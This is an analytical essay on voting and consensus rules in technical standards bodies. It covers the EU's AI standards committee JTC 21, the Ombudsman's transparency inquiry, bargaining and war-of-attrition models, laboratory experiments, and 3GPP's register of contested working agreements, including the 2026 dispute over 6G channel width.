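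On 8 June 2006, the IEEE's standards board suspended all the group's activities until 1 October, citing a lack of transparency and possible "dominance". In US standards procedures, dominance means using superior strength or representation to prevent fair consideration of other views. A majority alone does not amount to dominance, and a company with many voters could avoid it by dealing properly with its opponents' arguments.

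In September 2006 the board approved a plan to reorganise the group, which then got a new chair. The dispute over voting continued, and on 17 July 2007 the IEEE switched the group to entity voting, which gave each company or other organisation one vote however many people it sent. The IEEE approved the standard on 12 June 2008, but hardly anyone adopted it because the industry had moved on to other technologies. Control of the group would therefore have been worth little to Qualcomm. A harmonised standard is different because a company that ignores it still has to comply with the law behind it.

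### Rules against packing

The most common defence against people who join only for one vote is an attendance requirement. At 3GPP, a member organisation earns the right to vote in a group by attending its meetings. Hayes, in *A Look Inside Procedures for the New Age*, explains how the pandemic complicated this rule. Only in-person meetings had counted. From March 2022, members could also earn voting rights online, but this took slightly more meetings, and a member that skipped all the in-person meetings could lose its vote. 3GPP also held no formal votes at each group's first two meetings under the new rules, so that companies without voting rights had time to earn them.

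An attendance requirement would have stopped the Swedish newcomers, but it doesn't limit a large company that can send ten people to every meeting. It is also hardest on those who can't pay for flights and hotels.

Removing inactive experts has a similar drawback. Under ISO's rules, committee managers can have experts removed from a working group for persistently failing to attend or contribute. This gives convenors a more realistic idea of who is involved. But the rule is more likely to exclude a university lecturer who does the work unpaid, and may well miss a term's worth of meetings, than an employee whose job is standardisation.

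Disclosure helps in a different way, by letting participants give less weight to what an interested party says. The IEEE requires people in its working groups to disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for or sponsors their participation, so a consultant has to name the client. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, consultants in JTC 21 don't have to declare publicly who pays them, and speakers at meetings are identified only by name and country. The committee's internal platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

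This matters for consensus as well as for votes, because a convenor can't easily weigh an objection without knowing which interests the objectors represent. If seven experts from seven countries object, they might have reached their views independently, or they might all represent the same company. Experienced convenors probably know who most people work for, but they can't easily know who hired a particular consultant.

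Entity voting goes further by giving each organisation one vote, so a company can't gain votes by sending more people. It works less well if the company has many subsidiaries that each count as an organisation, or if it pays the fees of friendly small firms. It can also exclude people who don't represent an organisation, such as retired engineers.

3GPP limits the advantage of having many subsidiaries by capping each corporate group's votes. Its members join through seven regional standards bodies, and a multinational can have subsidiaries in several of them. According to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, since February 2024 the voting software has accepted at most 16 votes per ballot from members of the same corporate group, and at most eight from those that joined through the same regional body.

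For example, suppose a group has 12 subsidiaries in ETSI, the European partner, and 10 in CCSA, the Chinese one. It can cast eight votes through each partner, reaching the overall limit of 16, and the other six subsidiaries can't vote. If all 22 were in ETSI, the group would have only eight votes.

Sixteen votes is still a lot. If members cast 100 votes and a proposal needs 71% to pass, 30 "no" votes can block it, so two corporate groups at the limit could block it alone. A start-up with one membership has one vote. The caps also don't apply to a group's suppliers or customers, who may have good reasons to vote with it.

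None of these rules guarantees that different interests are represented. ANSI's traditional benchmark for this in the United States is that no single interest category should make up a majority of the people who vote on a standard, or more than a third if the standard is about safety. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, corporations would be just over the one-third limit in JTC 21 even without the consultancies. The comparison is rough because ANSI-style categories usually separate the companies that make a product from those that use it, and a hospital buying an AI system wants different things from the company selling it.

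At ISO and CEN, the main protection is the rule of one vote per country, which works only as well as the national mirror committees do. A national body can still join an ISO committee or upgrade to participating member (P-member) at any time. If it joins for one vote and then loses interest, it is automatically downgraded for missing important ballots, but too late to affect the vote it joined for.

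### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had made its own estimate of who was in JTC 21, and in May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for EN 18286. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold such documents. By then the campaigners had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should make standards bodies follow rules like those for its own expert groups, including public lists of members and declarations of interest.

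Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The letter to the Commission, published as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a request for documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. Anjinho also challenged the Commission's earlier statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail.

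In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had this duty. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, it explained, and it had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. But it rejected most of what the campaigners wanted:

- Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge.
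- The court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. In the Commission's view, a draft is not part of EU law until the standard is cited in the Official Journal, and minutes never are.
- Publishing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The first argument is a good reason not to exclude people with an interest, but it isn't a reason not to make them disclose it. The IEEE requires disclosure without excluding them. The Commission's only answer on disclosure was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

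The second argument now matters less for EN 18286. The Commission has cited that standard, as Arthur Cox reported, so by its own reasoning the finished text is part of EU law. The minutes that might show how experts settled the 1,288 comments are still private.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss what legal powers the Commission had to require more openness.

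European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Commission does not have to follow them, and CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, are outside her remit.

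Others have proposed changing the law. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, proposes amending the EU's standardisation regulation, partly to strengthen the role of civil society. Experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* suggested a "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of some standards for digital laws. The Commission's own reform, proposed in October 2026, would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and make it easier for small companies to take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). These aims may conflict, because a shorter timetable favours companies that can assign a team to a draft quickly.

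## Why the threat of a vote should matter, and when it should not

Seven countries out of 30 can't defeat a draft in an ISO ballot, but they may still win changes to it while the committee is looking for consensus. How much they can win depends partly on the threat of a vote, which is the prospect that a formal vote will settle the disagreement if talks fail. If everyone expects a vote, the seven may settle for little because they would probably lose it. If everyone expects the committee to keep talking, the seven can hold out for more.

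### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a majority wants to publish a text that is worth V to it. A minority, the holdout, will agree only in return for changes that cost the majority x. The majority can accept, which leaves it with V − x. Or it can go to a vote, which has a probability p of passing the original text and costs c in goodwill and delay whatever the result. If the vote fails, there is no standard and the majority gets nothing. On average a vote is therefore worth pV − c, and the majority prefers it to conceding when

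x > (1 − p)V + c

The right-hand side is the most the holdout can extract. If no vote is available, the majority has to concede or go without a standard, so it would give up anything less than V.

Suppose V is 100 and c is 15. If the majority has a 90% chance of winning, the cap is 10 + 15 = 25. If it has an even chance, the cap is 50 + 15 = 65. If it has a 15% chance, the cap is 85 + 15 = 100 and the threat is worthless, because the majority would lose as much by holding a vote as it could expect to gain.

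The holdout makes a similar calculation. Suppose it would lose 40 points if the original text passed and 5 points of goodwill if there were a vote, and every point the majority concedes is worth a point to it. If no vote is possible, the holdout can block the text, so it wants concessions worth at least 40 points before it agrees. If there would be a vote with even odds, it expects to lose 25 points by fighting, 20 from the text and 5 from the vote, so it is better off accepting any concession above 15. If the majority has a 90% chance of winning, the holdout expects to lose 41 points by fighting and would rather accept the text unchanged.

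| If talks fail | Least the holdout will accept | Most the majority will concede | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote is possible | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Vote, 50% chance of passing | 15 | 65 | 40 |
| Vote, 90% chance of passing | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

If the two sides split the difference, the threat of a vote that the majority will probably win cuts the concession from 70 to 12.5. Nobody votes in any of the three cases, because a deal spares both sides the burden of a vote. A standards body could therefore go years without a vote even though the possibility of one affected every text it published.

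In this model, the two sides vote only if they disagree about the odds. If the majority thinks it has a 90% chance and the holdout thinks the chance is 20%, the majority will concede at most 25 and the holdout will demand at least 27. A straw poll might prevent that vote by showing that one side is wrong.

The model is only an illustration. It treats each side as a single actor that knows what the other wants and can trade concessions of any size. It also assumes that a failed vote ends the project, although EN 18286 survived one. A majority that can try again loses less if a vote fails, so if it expects to rescue a text worth 60 after a defeat, the cap at even odds falls from 65 to 35.

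### When the threat is empty

The majority often can't call a vote by itself, because the chair decides this at W3C and at the committee stage in ISO and IEC. But the enquiry ballot takes place whether or not anyone asks for it, so nobody loses goodwill by insisting on it.

Even when a vote is certain to happen, the majority may not be confident of winning. Suppose 30 countries, all P-members, vote in an ISO enquiry ballot. Twenty firmly support the draft, five firmly oppose it and five are undecided. The draft fails if eight or more vote against it, so it passes only if no more than two of the undecided countries vote no. If each undecided country is equally likely to vote yes or no, the draft has a 50% chance and the cap is 65. If each has an 80% chance of voting yes, the draft has a 94% chance and the cap is about 21. Under simple majority rule, the 20 supporters would be enough and the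 cap would be 15. A majority therefore has to offer the minority more when the threshold is higher.

A vote may also do too much damage. The experts in a working group may have to work together for another two years, and those who lose the vote may stop writing text or reviewing other people's. If this makes c 75 instead of 15, the cap is 85 even for a majority with a 90% chance of winning.

Some standards are worth little unless the companies that were outvoted adopt them too. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how companies can make their products work together without a committee. They can each choose a technology and hope that others choose the same one, follow a market leader, or use converters. An outvoted company may prefer one of these to the standard it opposed. If a contested standard would be worth only 40 to the majority instead of 100, a vote with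 a 90% chance of success has an expected value of 0.9 × 40 − 15 = 21, and the majority would rather concede up to 79 than hold the vote.

The risk that outvoted companies won't follow a standard matters most for interfaces and signals, such as the AI preferences that the IETF is working on. A quality management standard is less vulnerable, since a company can benefit from following it even if its competitors don't. If it is also a harmonised standard, even a company that voted against it will probably want the presumption of conformity.

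Finally, members of today's majority may expect to be outvoted next time. A country that is usually in the minority has reason to protect the habit of consensus, even when it would win the current vote. In the model, this concern adds to c, the cost of voting. If c rises from 15 to 55, a majority with a 90% chance of winning will concede up to 65, as much as a majority with even odds would concede when c was 15. Farrell and Simcoe's earlier paper, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009), cites a finding by Maggi and Morelli that unanimity may be the best rule for an organisation that has to rely on its members to follow the rule voluntarily.

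### Minorities that want a vote

A minority can gain from a vote if it is large enough to block the text and the chair seems likely to overrule it. Suppose 11 of 30 P-members oppose a revised committee draft. A chair could decide that they are not an important part of the interests concerned and declare consensus. In a two-thirds vote, the draft would get only 63% and fail. The 11 can't demand that vote, but they can argue that consensus is doubtful enough to justify one. 3GPP members are in a stronger position because they can bring about a vote by challenging a chair's working agreement, which is a tentative majority decision.

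Even a minority that is certain to lose may get something by asking for a vote. When p is 100% in the model, the majority would still give up to 15 to avoid the trouble of a vote. The demand is more believable if the minority doesn't mind that trouble, for example because a company wants its customers to know that it opposed the standard.

### Waiting for the other side to give up

Without a vote, a dispute over two incompatible proposals may last until one side gives up. Economists call this a war of attrition. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two companies each sponsor a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. They can't compromise or pay each other. Both prefer either proposal to no standard, but each would rather win, perhaps because it already sells a product based on its own proposal. When one concedes, the winner gets W times the quality of the winning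 proposal and the loser gets L times that quality, with W greater than L.

The best argument for letting companies hold out is that the committee gets the better standard. A company with a good proposal gains more from winning than a company with a poor one, but if it concedes, the quality of its own proposal no longer matters. It therefore holds out longer, and the company with the worse proposal gives up first.

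The drawback is delay, which grows with the companies' vested interest, v = (W − L)/L. When a company with a proposal of quality q concedes, the share of the standard's value that remains is

[K(q)/μ]^v

Here μ is the average quality of proposals and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals of quality q or higher. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes (1 − q²)^v.

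Suppose the two proposals have qualities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the winner gets twice as much as the loser, so that v = 1. The company with the 0.8 proposal holds out until 64% of the value is lost, and the committee gets a standard that is only one-eighth better. The deadlock lasts longest when both proposals are good, although the choice between them matters least then.

Making delay more expensive doesn't help in this model. The companies give up sooner, but by then they have lost the same share of the value.

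A neutral tie-breaker can help even without knowing which proposal is better. The tie-breaker lets the companies hold out for a while, so that any very poor proposal drops out, and then chooses at random between those that remain. If quality is spread evenly and v = 1, the best time to step in is when companies with proposals of quality below one-third have given up. Waiting until then loses 11% of the value. The table compares the average quality of the chosen proposal after deducting the loss from delay.

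| How the committee chooses | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until one company gives up | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Tosses a coin at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Waits for a while, then tosses a coin | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Somehow picks the better proposal at once | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the companies have a lot at stake, waiting for consensus is worse than tossing a coin at the start. In the model, a tie-breaker does not make companies work less on improving their proposals, because the winner gets its reward sooner.

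Farrell and Simcoe suggest the tie-breaker could be a neutral member with a decisive vote, a government agency that will choose by a deadline, or a customer large enough to settle the matter by buying one of the products. They don't recommend that standards bodies toss coins, which could encourage companies to submit poor proposals. A ballot among interested companies is different from any of these methods. It may do better than a coin toss if the voters know something about quality, and worse if one side has filled the meeting with its supporters.

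The timing of the tie-breaker's intervention also affects how companies behave before it. If they expect the tie-breaker to step in earlier than the best moment, some hold out until the deadline and then concede all at once. If they expect it to step in later, concessions stop for a while before the deadline. A committee that seems stuck a month before a ballot may therefore be waiting for the ballot.

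The assumption that compromise is impossible fits a choice between two radio technologies better than it fits a clause about human oversight of AI, which a committee can reword in many ways. Patience may also reflect a company's size rather than the quality of its proposal, since a large company can often wait longer than a start-up that needs a standard to sell its product. Holding out may therefore favour large companies' proposals.

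Standards committees usually have more than two members, and supporters of the same proposal don't all care about it equally. Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Voting as a War of Attrition*, studied groups that choose between two options under a supermajority rule. Each member's losses grow the longer they hold out, and the group adopts an option once opposition to it falls below a set level. People who care more hold out longer, so the result depends on how strongly members feel as well as how many support each option. In the laboratory experiments, this produced better results overall than a simple majority vote would have, even after subtracting the losses from waiting.

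In these experiments, the larger side tended to lose members early because people stopped paying to hold out when their support did not seem necessary. This gave the minority more influence than it would have had under simple majority rule. Groups wasted less time when everyone could talk together beforehand, but they were worse at choosing the option that mattered more to people. When only allies could talk to each other, groups chose better but saved little time, if any.

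These results apply when everyone agrees that the group must choose something. A company that would be happy with no standard loses nothing by waiting, and can outlast people who care much more about the subject.

### Commercial conflict at the IETF

The IETF is a good place to study wars of attrition because its working groups can't vote on a standard. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) examined how these groups coped as the internet became commercial. The share of participants from the private sector rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

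Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. To measure commercial interest, he calculated the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that belonged to companies, and nicknamed it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. But commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as more complicated technology. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the same groups' informational and experimental documents. Those documents go through the same process, but companies have little reason to fight over them because the IETF does not endorse them.

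Standards took an average of 774 days and the other documents 595. Each extra percentage point of company participation in a group widened this gap by 7.8 days. The company share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months for a typical standard.

The estimated effect falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents only within the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days when he allows for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts off the standards track. The effect was largest for applications and the protocols that carry their data, where companies were developing new products, and smallest for the well-established technology underneath.

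The gap between standards and other documents was also about five months wider when an author came from a university or non-profit. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. A large company can offer a patent licence or support a rival's proposal in another group, while a professor with one proposal can't. The five-month difference is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same group.

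The study is good evidence that commercial conflict slows consensus, but it can't show that votes would have been faster, because none of the groups held any. Some of the delay may also have been worthwhile. In Simcoe's own bargaining model, a committee may be right to wait while the technology improves, but it waits too long when members care which proposal wins and have no easy way to compensate the losers.

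### Unanimity and majority rule in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can change the voting rule and keep everything else the same. Many test a 1962 argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that requiring more people to agree protects each person from harmful decisions but also gives each one more reason to hold out for a better deal.

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. Each student proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and a computer picked one of them to count. If that proposal failed, the £20 shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students needed a majority to pass a proposal and half needed unanimity. In theory, the first proposal should always pass under either rule, because a sensible proposer offers the others just enough to accept.

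In practice, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Among students offered about 30% of the money, which in theory should be just enough for them to accept, 64% refused under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg think refusing felt riskier under majority rule because the next proposer could leave out anyone who had refused. A holdout who fears a vote is in a similar position.

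The students had good reason to fear majority rule. It saved time, but in the last ten of the 15 games played under it, more than three-quarters of the proposals gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, almost everyone was offered at least 30%.

In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) repeated the experiment with 101 students in groups of three and seven. This time the money shrank by half after each failure.

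| First-round proposals that passed | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, 2013 experiment | 87% | 70% |
| Groups of three, 2014 experiment | 88% | 74% |
| Groups of seven, 2014 experiment | 75% | 67% |

Unanimity again caused more delay, although the difference was no greater in the larger groups. But the students were not consistently more likely to reject similar offers under unanimity. Much of the delay seems to come from needing more people to accept each proposal. In the groups of three, students accepted 84% of other students' proposals under unanimity, but fewer proposals passed because both of the others had to accept.

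The incentive to act tough may be stronger when people don't know how much the others need a deal. In *Legislative bargaining with private information* (2025), Piazolo and Vanberg modelled a proposer bargaining with two people, each with a secret fallback if the talks collapse. Under unanimity, voting no can make someone's fallback look better than it is and lead to a higher offer. Under majority rule, the proposer may turn to the other person instead. In a second 2025 paper with the same main title, they tested this and found that people did use "no" votes as signals under unanimity, and that groups agreed less often than under majority rule. The results for majority rule matched the theory less well.

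Most of these experiments did not let people talk, whereas standards committees talk at length. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, describes work by Agranov and Tergiman in which free discussion greatly reduced the delay under unanimity. Under that rule people mostly talked in public and about fairness, while under majority rule they mostly talked in private and competed to offer the proposer their vote for the smallest share. In a later experiment by Merkel and Vanberg, each second of talking increased the risk that the game would end without a deal, and groups that needed unanimity talked for longer and failed more often. Discussion may therefore help a consensus committee less when it has a deadline.

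The experiments also use a single decision rule, while an ISO committee seeks consensus first and holds a ballot later. And discussion can't increase the £20 that the students divide, but it can help experts improve a draft.

Majority rule can be less efficient than unanimity when the amount at stake changes over time. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) reports an experiment that supports this. The likely reason is that people under majority rule accept an early deal for fear of being left out of a better one later. A committee choosing a test for AI agents could also settle too early if it votes while researchers are still working out which tests predict failures in use.

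## Challenges and votes at 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body

The laboratory experiments used students and small sums of money. The best public record of what real standards writers do when consensus fails comes from 3GPP. Its member companies join through seven partner standards bodies in Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Two of its three branches met in Goa in February 2026, with about 800 delegates from 240 member companies, according to 3GPP's *Working Groups go to GOA* (2026).

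3GPP approved its first work item for 6G in March 2026, as the industry association GSMA (2026) reported. Some of the 6G work involves AI, such as using machine learning to predict when a phone will need to switch to another cell.

3GPP keeps a public register of decisions that its chairs made despite sustained opposition, including whether anyone challenged the decision and how the challenge ended. Most committees leave little record of the disagreements they settle, and SC 42 and JTC 21 seem to have no similar register. The 3GPP disputes are mostly about radio and network engineering, but objectors can give way, bargain or force a vote, just as they could in a dispute about AI.

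### How a challenge works

Article 25 of 3GPP's current *Working Procedures* (2026), in effect since 13 January 2026, requires groups to try to reach consensus on every issue. If they fail, the chair can call a vote or declare a working agreement, which lets the work go ahead on the majority's terms for the time being. 3GPP added working agreements to its rules in 2009 for cases where a clear majority prefers one approach and a small minority keeps opposing it.

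1. The chair declares the working agreement, which goes into the meeting report and the public register.
2. The group carries on with its work on that basis.
3. Any organisation that wants to challenge the agreement tells the chair at least seven days before the next meeting. This can be a meeting of the group itself or of the plenary above it, whichever comes first, but a meeting less than 14 days away doesn't count.
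4. If nobody challenges the agreement in time, it stands and the issue is closed.
5. If somebody does, the members vote at that next meeting, unless all the challengers withdraw.

The agreement stands if at least 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, are in favour. If it fails, the group must reverse every change it made based on the agreement and return to seeking consensus. A successful challenger can therefore undo a decision but can't impose a different one, and the majority can try again with a new text.

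Article 26 gives one vote to each member with voting rights in the group, subject to the caps on corporate groups. A company normally earns voting rights by attending two face-to-face meetings, and loses them by missing three in a row. It can carry proxy votes for up to five other members. An ordinary vote needs a quorum of 30% of the voting members, but 3GPP dropped this requirement for challenges in 2020. At a face-to-face meeting, only people in the room can vote or object, so a company following online can't hold up consensus.

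3GPP's formal definition of consensus is almost the same as ISO's, but in practice its chairs have often treated opposition from one or two companies as preventing consensus. This lets small minorities insist on a vote, which they can't do in ISO.

### What the register shows

An archived copy of 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* from November 2024 lists 60 entries, the oldest from 2011.

| How the dispute ended | Entries | Without the duplicate |
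|---|---|---|
| Nobody challenged the agreement by the deadline | 37 | 37 |
| The objectors withdrew their objection | 4 | 4 |
| The challengers withdrew their challenge | 3 | 3 |
| The two sides found a compromise | 7 | 7 |
| A vote confirmed the agreement | 4 | 3 |
| A vote overturned the agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 59 |

Entries 20 and 21 record the same dispute, about the grid of frequencies on which a phone looks for a 5G cell. They have the same text, document number, dates and result, so somebody probably entered it twice. That leaves 59 disputes, eight of which ended in a vote.

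In 63% of the 59 disputes, nobody challenged the working agreement. When members did vote, they overturned it five times out of eight, even though chairs are supposed to declare a working agreement only when the opposition is small. Challengers choose which disputes to take to a vote. A company has good reason to continue if it finds that a third of the members agree with it, but will usually stop before a vote if it finds no allies.

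The five defeats are only about 8% of all working agreements. Even in those cases, the chair may have been right that most members were in favour, since an agreement with 65% support still fails.

Four of the eight votes seem to have taken place between September 2023 and September 2024, and three of those four went against the chair. Eight votes are too few to show whether 3GPP has become more contentious or just had a difficult year.

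### Votes that the register leaves out

3GPP also keeps a list of its elections and technical votes, which seems to disagree with the register. The register lists entry 39 as a withdrawn challenge and entries 63 and 65 as compromises, but the list of votes includes a ballot for each, with a link to the results.

Both records could be correct. Challengers can withdraw at any point, so the challenger in entry 39 may have done so after the ballot opened on 15 April 2021. For the other two, in September 2024, members may have reached a compromise during the ballot or used the ballot to approve one. They may also have voted the agreement down and then found a compromise, as they are supposed to do under the rules. A ballot in November 2021 may have concerned entry 41, another compromise.

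If entries 39, 63 and 65 count as votes, the number of votes rises from eight to 11, compromises fall to five and withdrawn challenges fall to two. The register's classification is more useful for showing how a dispute ended, but a vote was a real possibility in these three cases because somebody had already set up the ballot.

The list covers March 2021 to May 2025 and contains 17 technical ballots and more than 100 elections. One of the ballots, in December 2024, was about working agreement 66, which is too recent to appear in the archived register. Eight others, at five meetings, don't match any entry in the register. Chairs may have called these votes directly under article 25, without first declaring a working agreement.

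Six of those eight ballots came in pairs, labelled as first and second questions. This fits a rule for choosing between two options. The chair chooses which option goes first and must hold a yes-or-no vote on it, then hold one on the other only if the first fails. Suppose 45 members prefer option A, 45 prefer option B and ten don't mind, but nearly all of them would accept either to get the matter settled. Whichever option comes first will probably get the required 71%, and the members will never vote on the other.

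### Two objectors, three outcomes

The register does not give vote counts, but three of its entries include the number of objectors, and in each case there were two.

In March 2016, 18 organisations supported sending a draft to the plenary for approval, and two objected. The draft covered audio and video for push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service for emergency workers. The two organisations later withdrew their objection. In a vote split the same way, the draft would have had 90% support.

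In November 2019, 12 companies wanted some procedures for temporarily regrouping users removed from the next release of the specifications, because there was no progress on making them secure. Two companies objected. The group moved the procedures to the following release to allow more time for a solution. Nobody challenged this agreement, and the register lists it as "unchallenged", though the objectors had already won a concession.

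In the third case, the radio plenary approved three corrections to the 5G specifications in March 2019. The corrections concerned whether a phone can measure a certain reference signal when the signal's settings differ from those of the channel that triggers the measurement. Two companies maintained their objection, so the plenary used a working agreement, but members overturned it at the next plenary.

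Two votes alone could have defeated the agreement only if six or fewer members had voted, which is hard to imagine at a plenary. The objectors may have won over other companies in the two months before the deadline for a challenge. Some companies may have disliked the corrections from the start but left the arguing to others. The two objectors may also have had many votes between them, because 3GPP did not yet cap the votes of corporate groups. The chair's count of two companies could therefore have been accurate even though it was a poor guide to how the vote would go.

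### What silence can mean

The 37 unchallenged agreements are the hardest to interpret. Four of them name a single objector: Qualcomm in 2011 and 2014, and Nokia Siemens Networks and Broadcom in 2012. A company without allies has almost no chance of getting 29% of the votes, so fear of losing would explain why none of the four objections led to a challenge. But a company might also object formally to put its position on record, perhaps to show a customer, without ever intending to bring a challenge.

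In October 2014, a working group adopted limits on the interference that phones may cause in a band around 700 MHz, despite opposition from a small minority. The working agreement made the threat of a vote explicit by including the exact question that members would vote on if anyone challenged it. Nobody challenged it, perhaps because the objectors expected to lose, or because they were content with the text once they saw the rest of the package.

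Companies sometimes don't object because the agreement is already a compromise. In June 2014, members of another group proposed different values for a number it had to set. The group averaged all the proposals, then averaged the result with the second least stringent proposal. A company that disliked the outcome would have had trouble arguing that the group had ignored its views.

Others may have run out of time. One agreement entered the register in February 2016, four days before the deadline for challenges, while other agreements were open to challenge for more than two months. A company that needs approval from its headquarters to make a challenge may not get it in four days.

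The register also omits every dispute that ended before a chair declared a working agreement. *How a 3GPP meeting decides, and the word it decides in*, a guide to 3GPP's procedures, counts 516,786 change requests in an archive that goes back to 1998. The 59 disputes in 13 years are few by comparison. The guide also counts 16,137 documents that ended as "not pursued", a phrase 3GPP introduced because some people found "rejected" too harsh. Some of their sponsors probably gave up because they expected to lose a vote. Others may have changed their minds, or lost interest when their company dropped a product.

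Decisions made by email between meetings leave even less evidence. If nobody comments within the allowed period, usually two weeks, the proposal is agreed automatically.

A researcher could learn more from the meeting documents, which often show which companies supported each option before the chair stepped in. If objectors backed by 35% of members won concessions much more often than those backed by 20%, that would suggest that the 71% threshold affects the bargaining. If larger minorities won more concessions but there was no jump near 29%, chairs and majorities might be trying harder to accommodate larger groups, whether or not the majority could win a vote.

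### The dispute over 6G channels at 7 GHz

The clearest recent case is a dispute from early 2026 about the width of 6G channels. A channel is the block of radio spectrum that a phone and a network use to communicate. A wider channel carries more data, but the phone needs more complicated hardware and uses more power. *Building the 6G standard* (Montojo, 2026), a sponsored article by Qualcomm's vice-president for technical standards, gives 100 MHz as the typical width for 5G in mid-band spectrum. For 6G, companies were considering 200 or 400 MHz in the band around 7 GHz, which is likely to be one of the most important for 6G.

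One working group agreed in October 2025 to assume a maximum of 400 MHz on the network's side, according to 3GPP. RAN4, the group responsible for radio performance, discussed what phones should support when it met in Gothenburg from 9 to 13 February 2026. A draft from that meeting, 3GPP's *WF on [118][101-A] 6GR system parameter (part I)* (2026), describes the main positions. Many companies, especially device makers, wanted a maximum of 200 MHz in both directions. Some wanted 400 MHz, perhaps only for expensive phones or only for the downlink, which carries data from the network to the phone. Others preferred to reach 400 MHz by combining two 200 MHz channels, a technique called carrier aggregation.

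An important part of the argument was whether to use one wide channel or two narrower ones. Two channels are easier on the phone's radio hardware, but Montojo argues that they respond slowly to sudden bursts of data because the network needs time to switch the second one on and off. RAN4 could not agree whether the difference mattered much in practice.

The chair declared a working agreement, and somebody challenged it. The plenary was due to open in Fukuoka on 9 March, so the deadline for a challenge would have been 2 March, 17 days after the Gothenburg meeting ended. *The 7 GHz Bandwidth Deal* (2026), an account by the wireless research company Ofinno, reports that after a long debate the plenary approved a compromise, document RP-260798, and cancelled the vote.

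| | Recommended in the February draft | Working agreement, February | Compromise, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downlink | 200 MHz as a baseline, with wider channels possible after the first 6G release | 400 MHz feasible and preferable for networks; achievable for phones, but most chipset makers prefer 200 MHz | Specifications support 200 MHz, 400 MHz and widths in between; 400 MHz is optional for phones |
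| One channel or two | Not settled | No consensus on whether it makes a practical difference | Phones may use one or two sets of radio hardware, but must behave as if there were one channel |
| Uplink (phone to network) | 200 MHz as a baseline, with wider channels possible after the first 6G release | 200 MHz as a baseline for phones; most device makers consider 400 MHz infeasible | Groups study a maximum of 200 MHz; 400 MHz has to wait until after Release 20, the current study phase |

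The compromise hardly changed the uplink terms. On the downlink, it settled what the specifications would contain, whereas the working agreement had mostly described the disagreement. Supporters of wide channels got 400 MHz into the specifications, but device makers did not have to build it into every phone. The most inventive part is the middle row, which lets device makers use two sets of hardware, the easier option for them, as long as the network can treat the result as a single channel, as the other side wanted.

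The threat of a vote may have prompted the settlement, which the parties reached at the meeting where the vote was due, just in time to avoid it. Ofinno adds that voting would have forced companies to take public positions, which could have hardened the disagreement. In terms of the bargaining model, both sides may have preferred making concessions to facing a vote.

But the challenge also moved the dispute from radio specialists to the plenary, where more senior people could look for a deal. They had a strong reason to find one, with or without a vote, because several other groups needed to know the channel width to continue their work.

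The register offers some support for this second explanation. Of its 59 disputes, 33 were due to go to a plenary if anyone challenged the agreement, and six of those ended in compromise. Of the 26 that would have stayed in a working group, only one ended in compromise. Members could have voted at either level, so the difference suggests the move to a plenary helps produce compromise. The numbers are small, though, and the disputes that reach plenaries may differ in other ways. Ofinno does not name the challengers, so it is hard to tell whether they got what they wanted.

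The compromise has held so far, but it left many details unsettled. In May 2026, RAN4 was still working out whether a phone with two sets of hardware needs a gap between the two halves of its channel, and whether the network should know where the boundary is, according to 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [119][101-A] 6G system parameter (part I)* (2026). According to Montojo, the June plenary reviewed the basic elements of 6G radio, including channel width, and found enough progress on most of them that it did not need to step in.

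### Arguments about AI features

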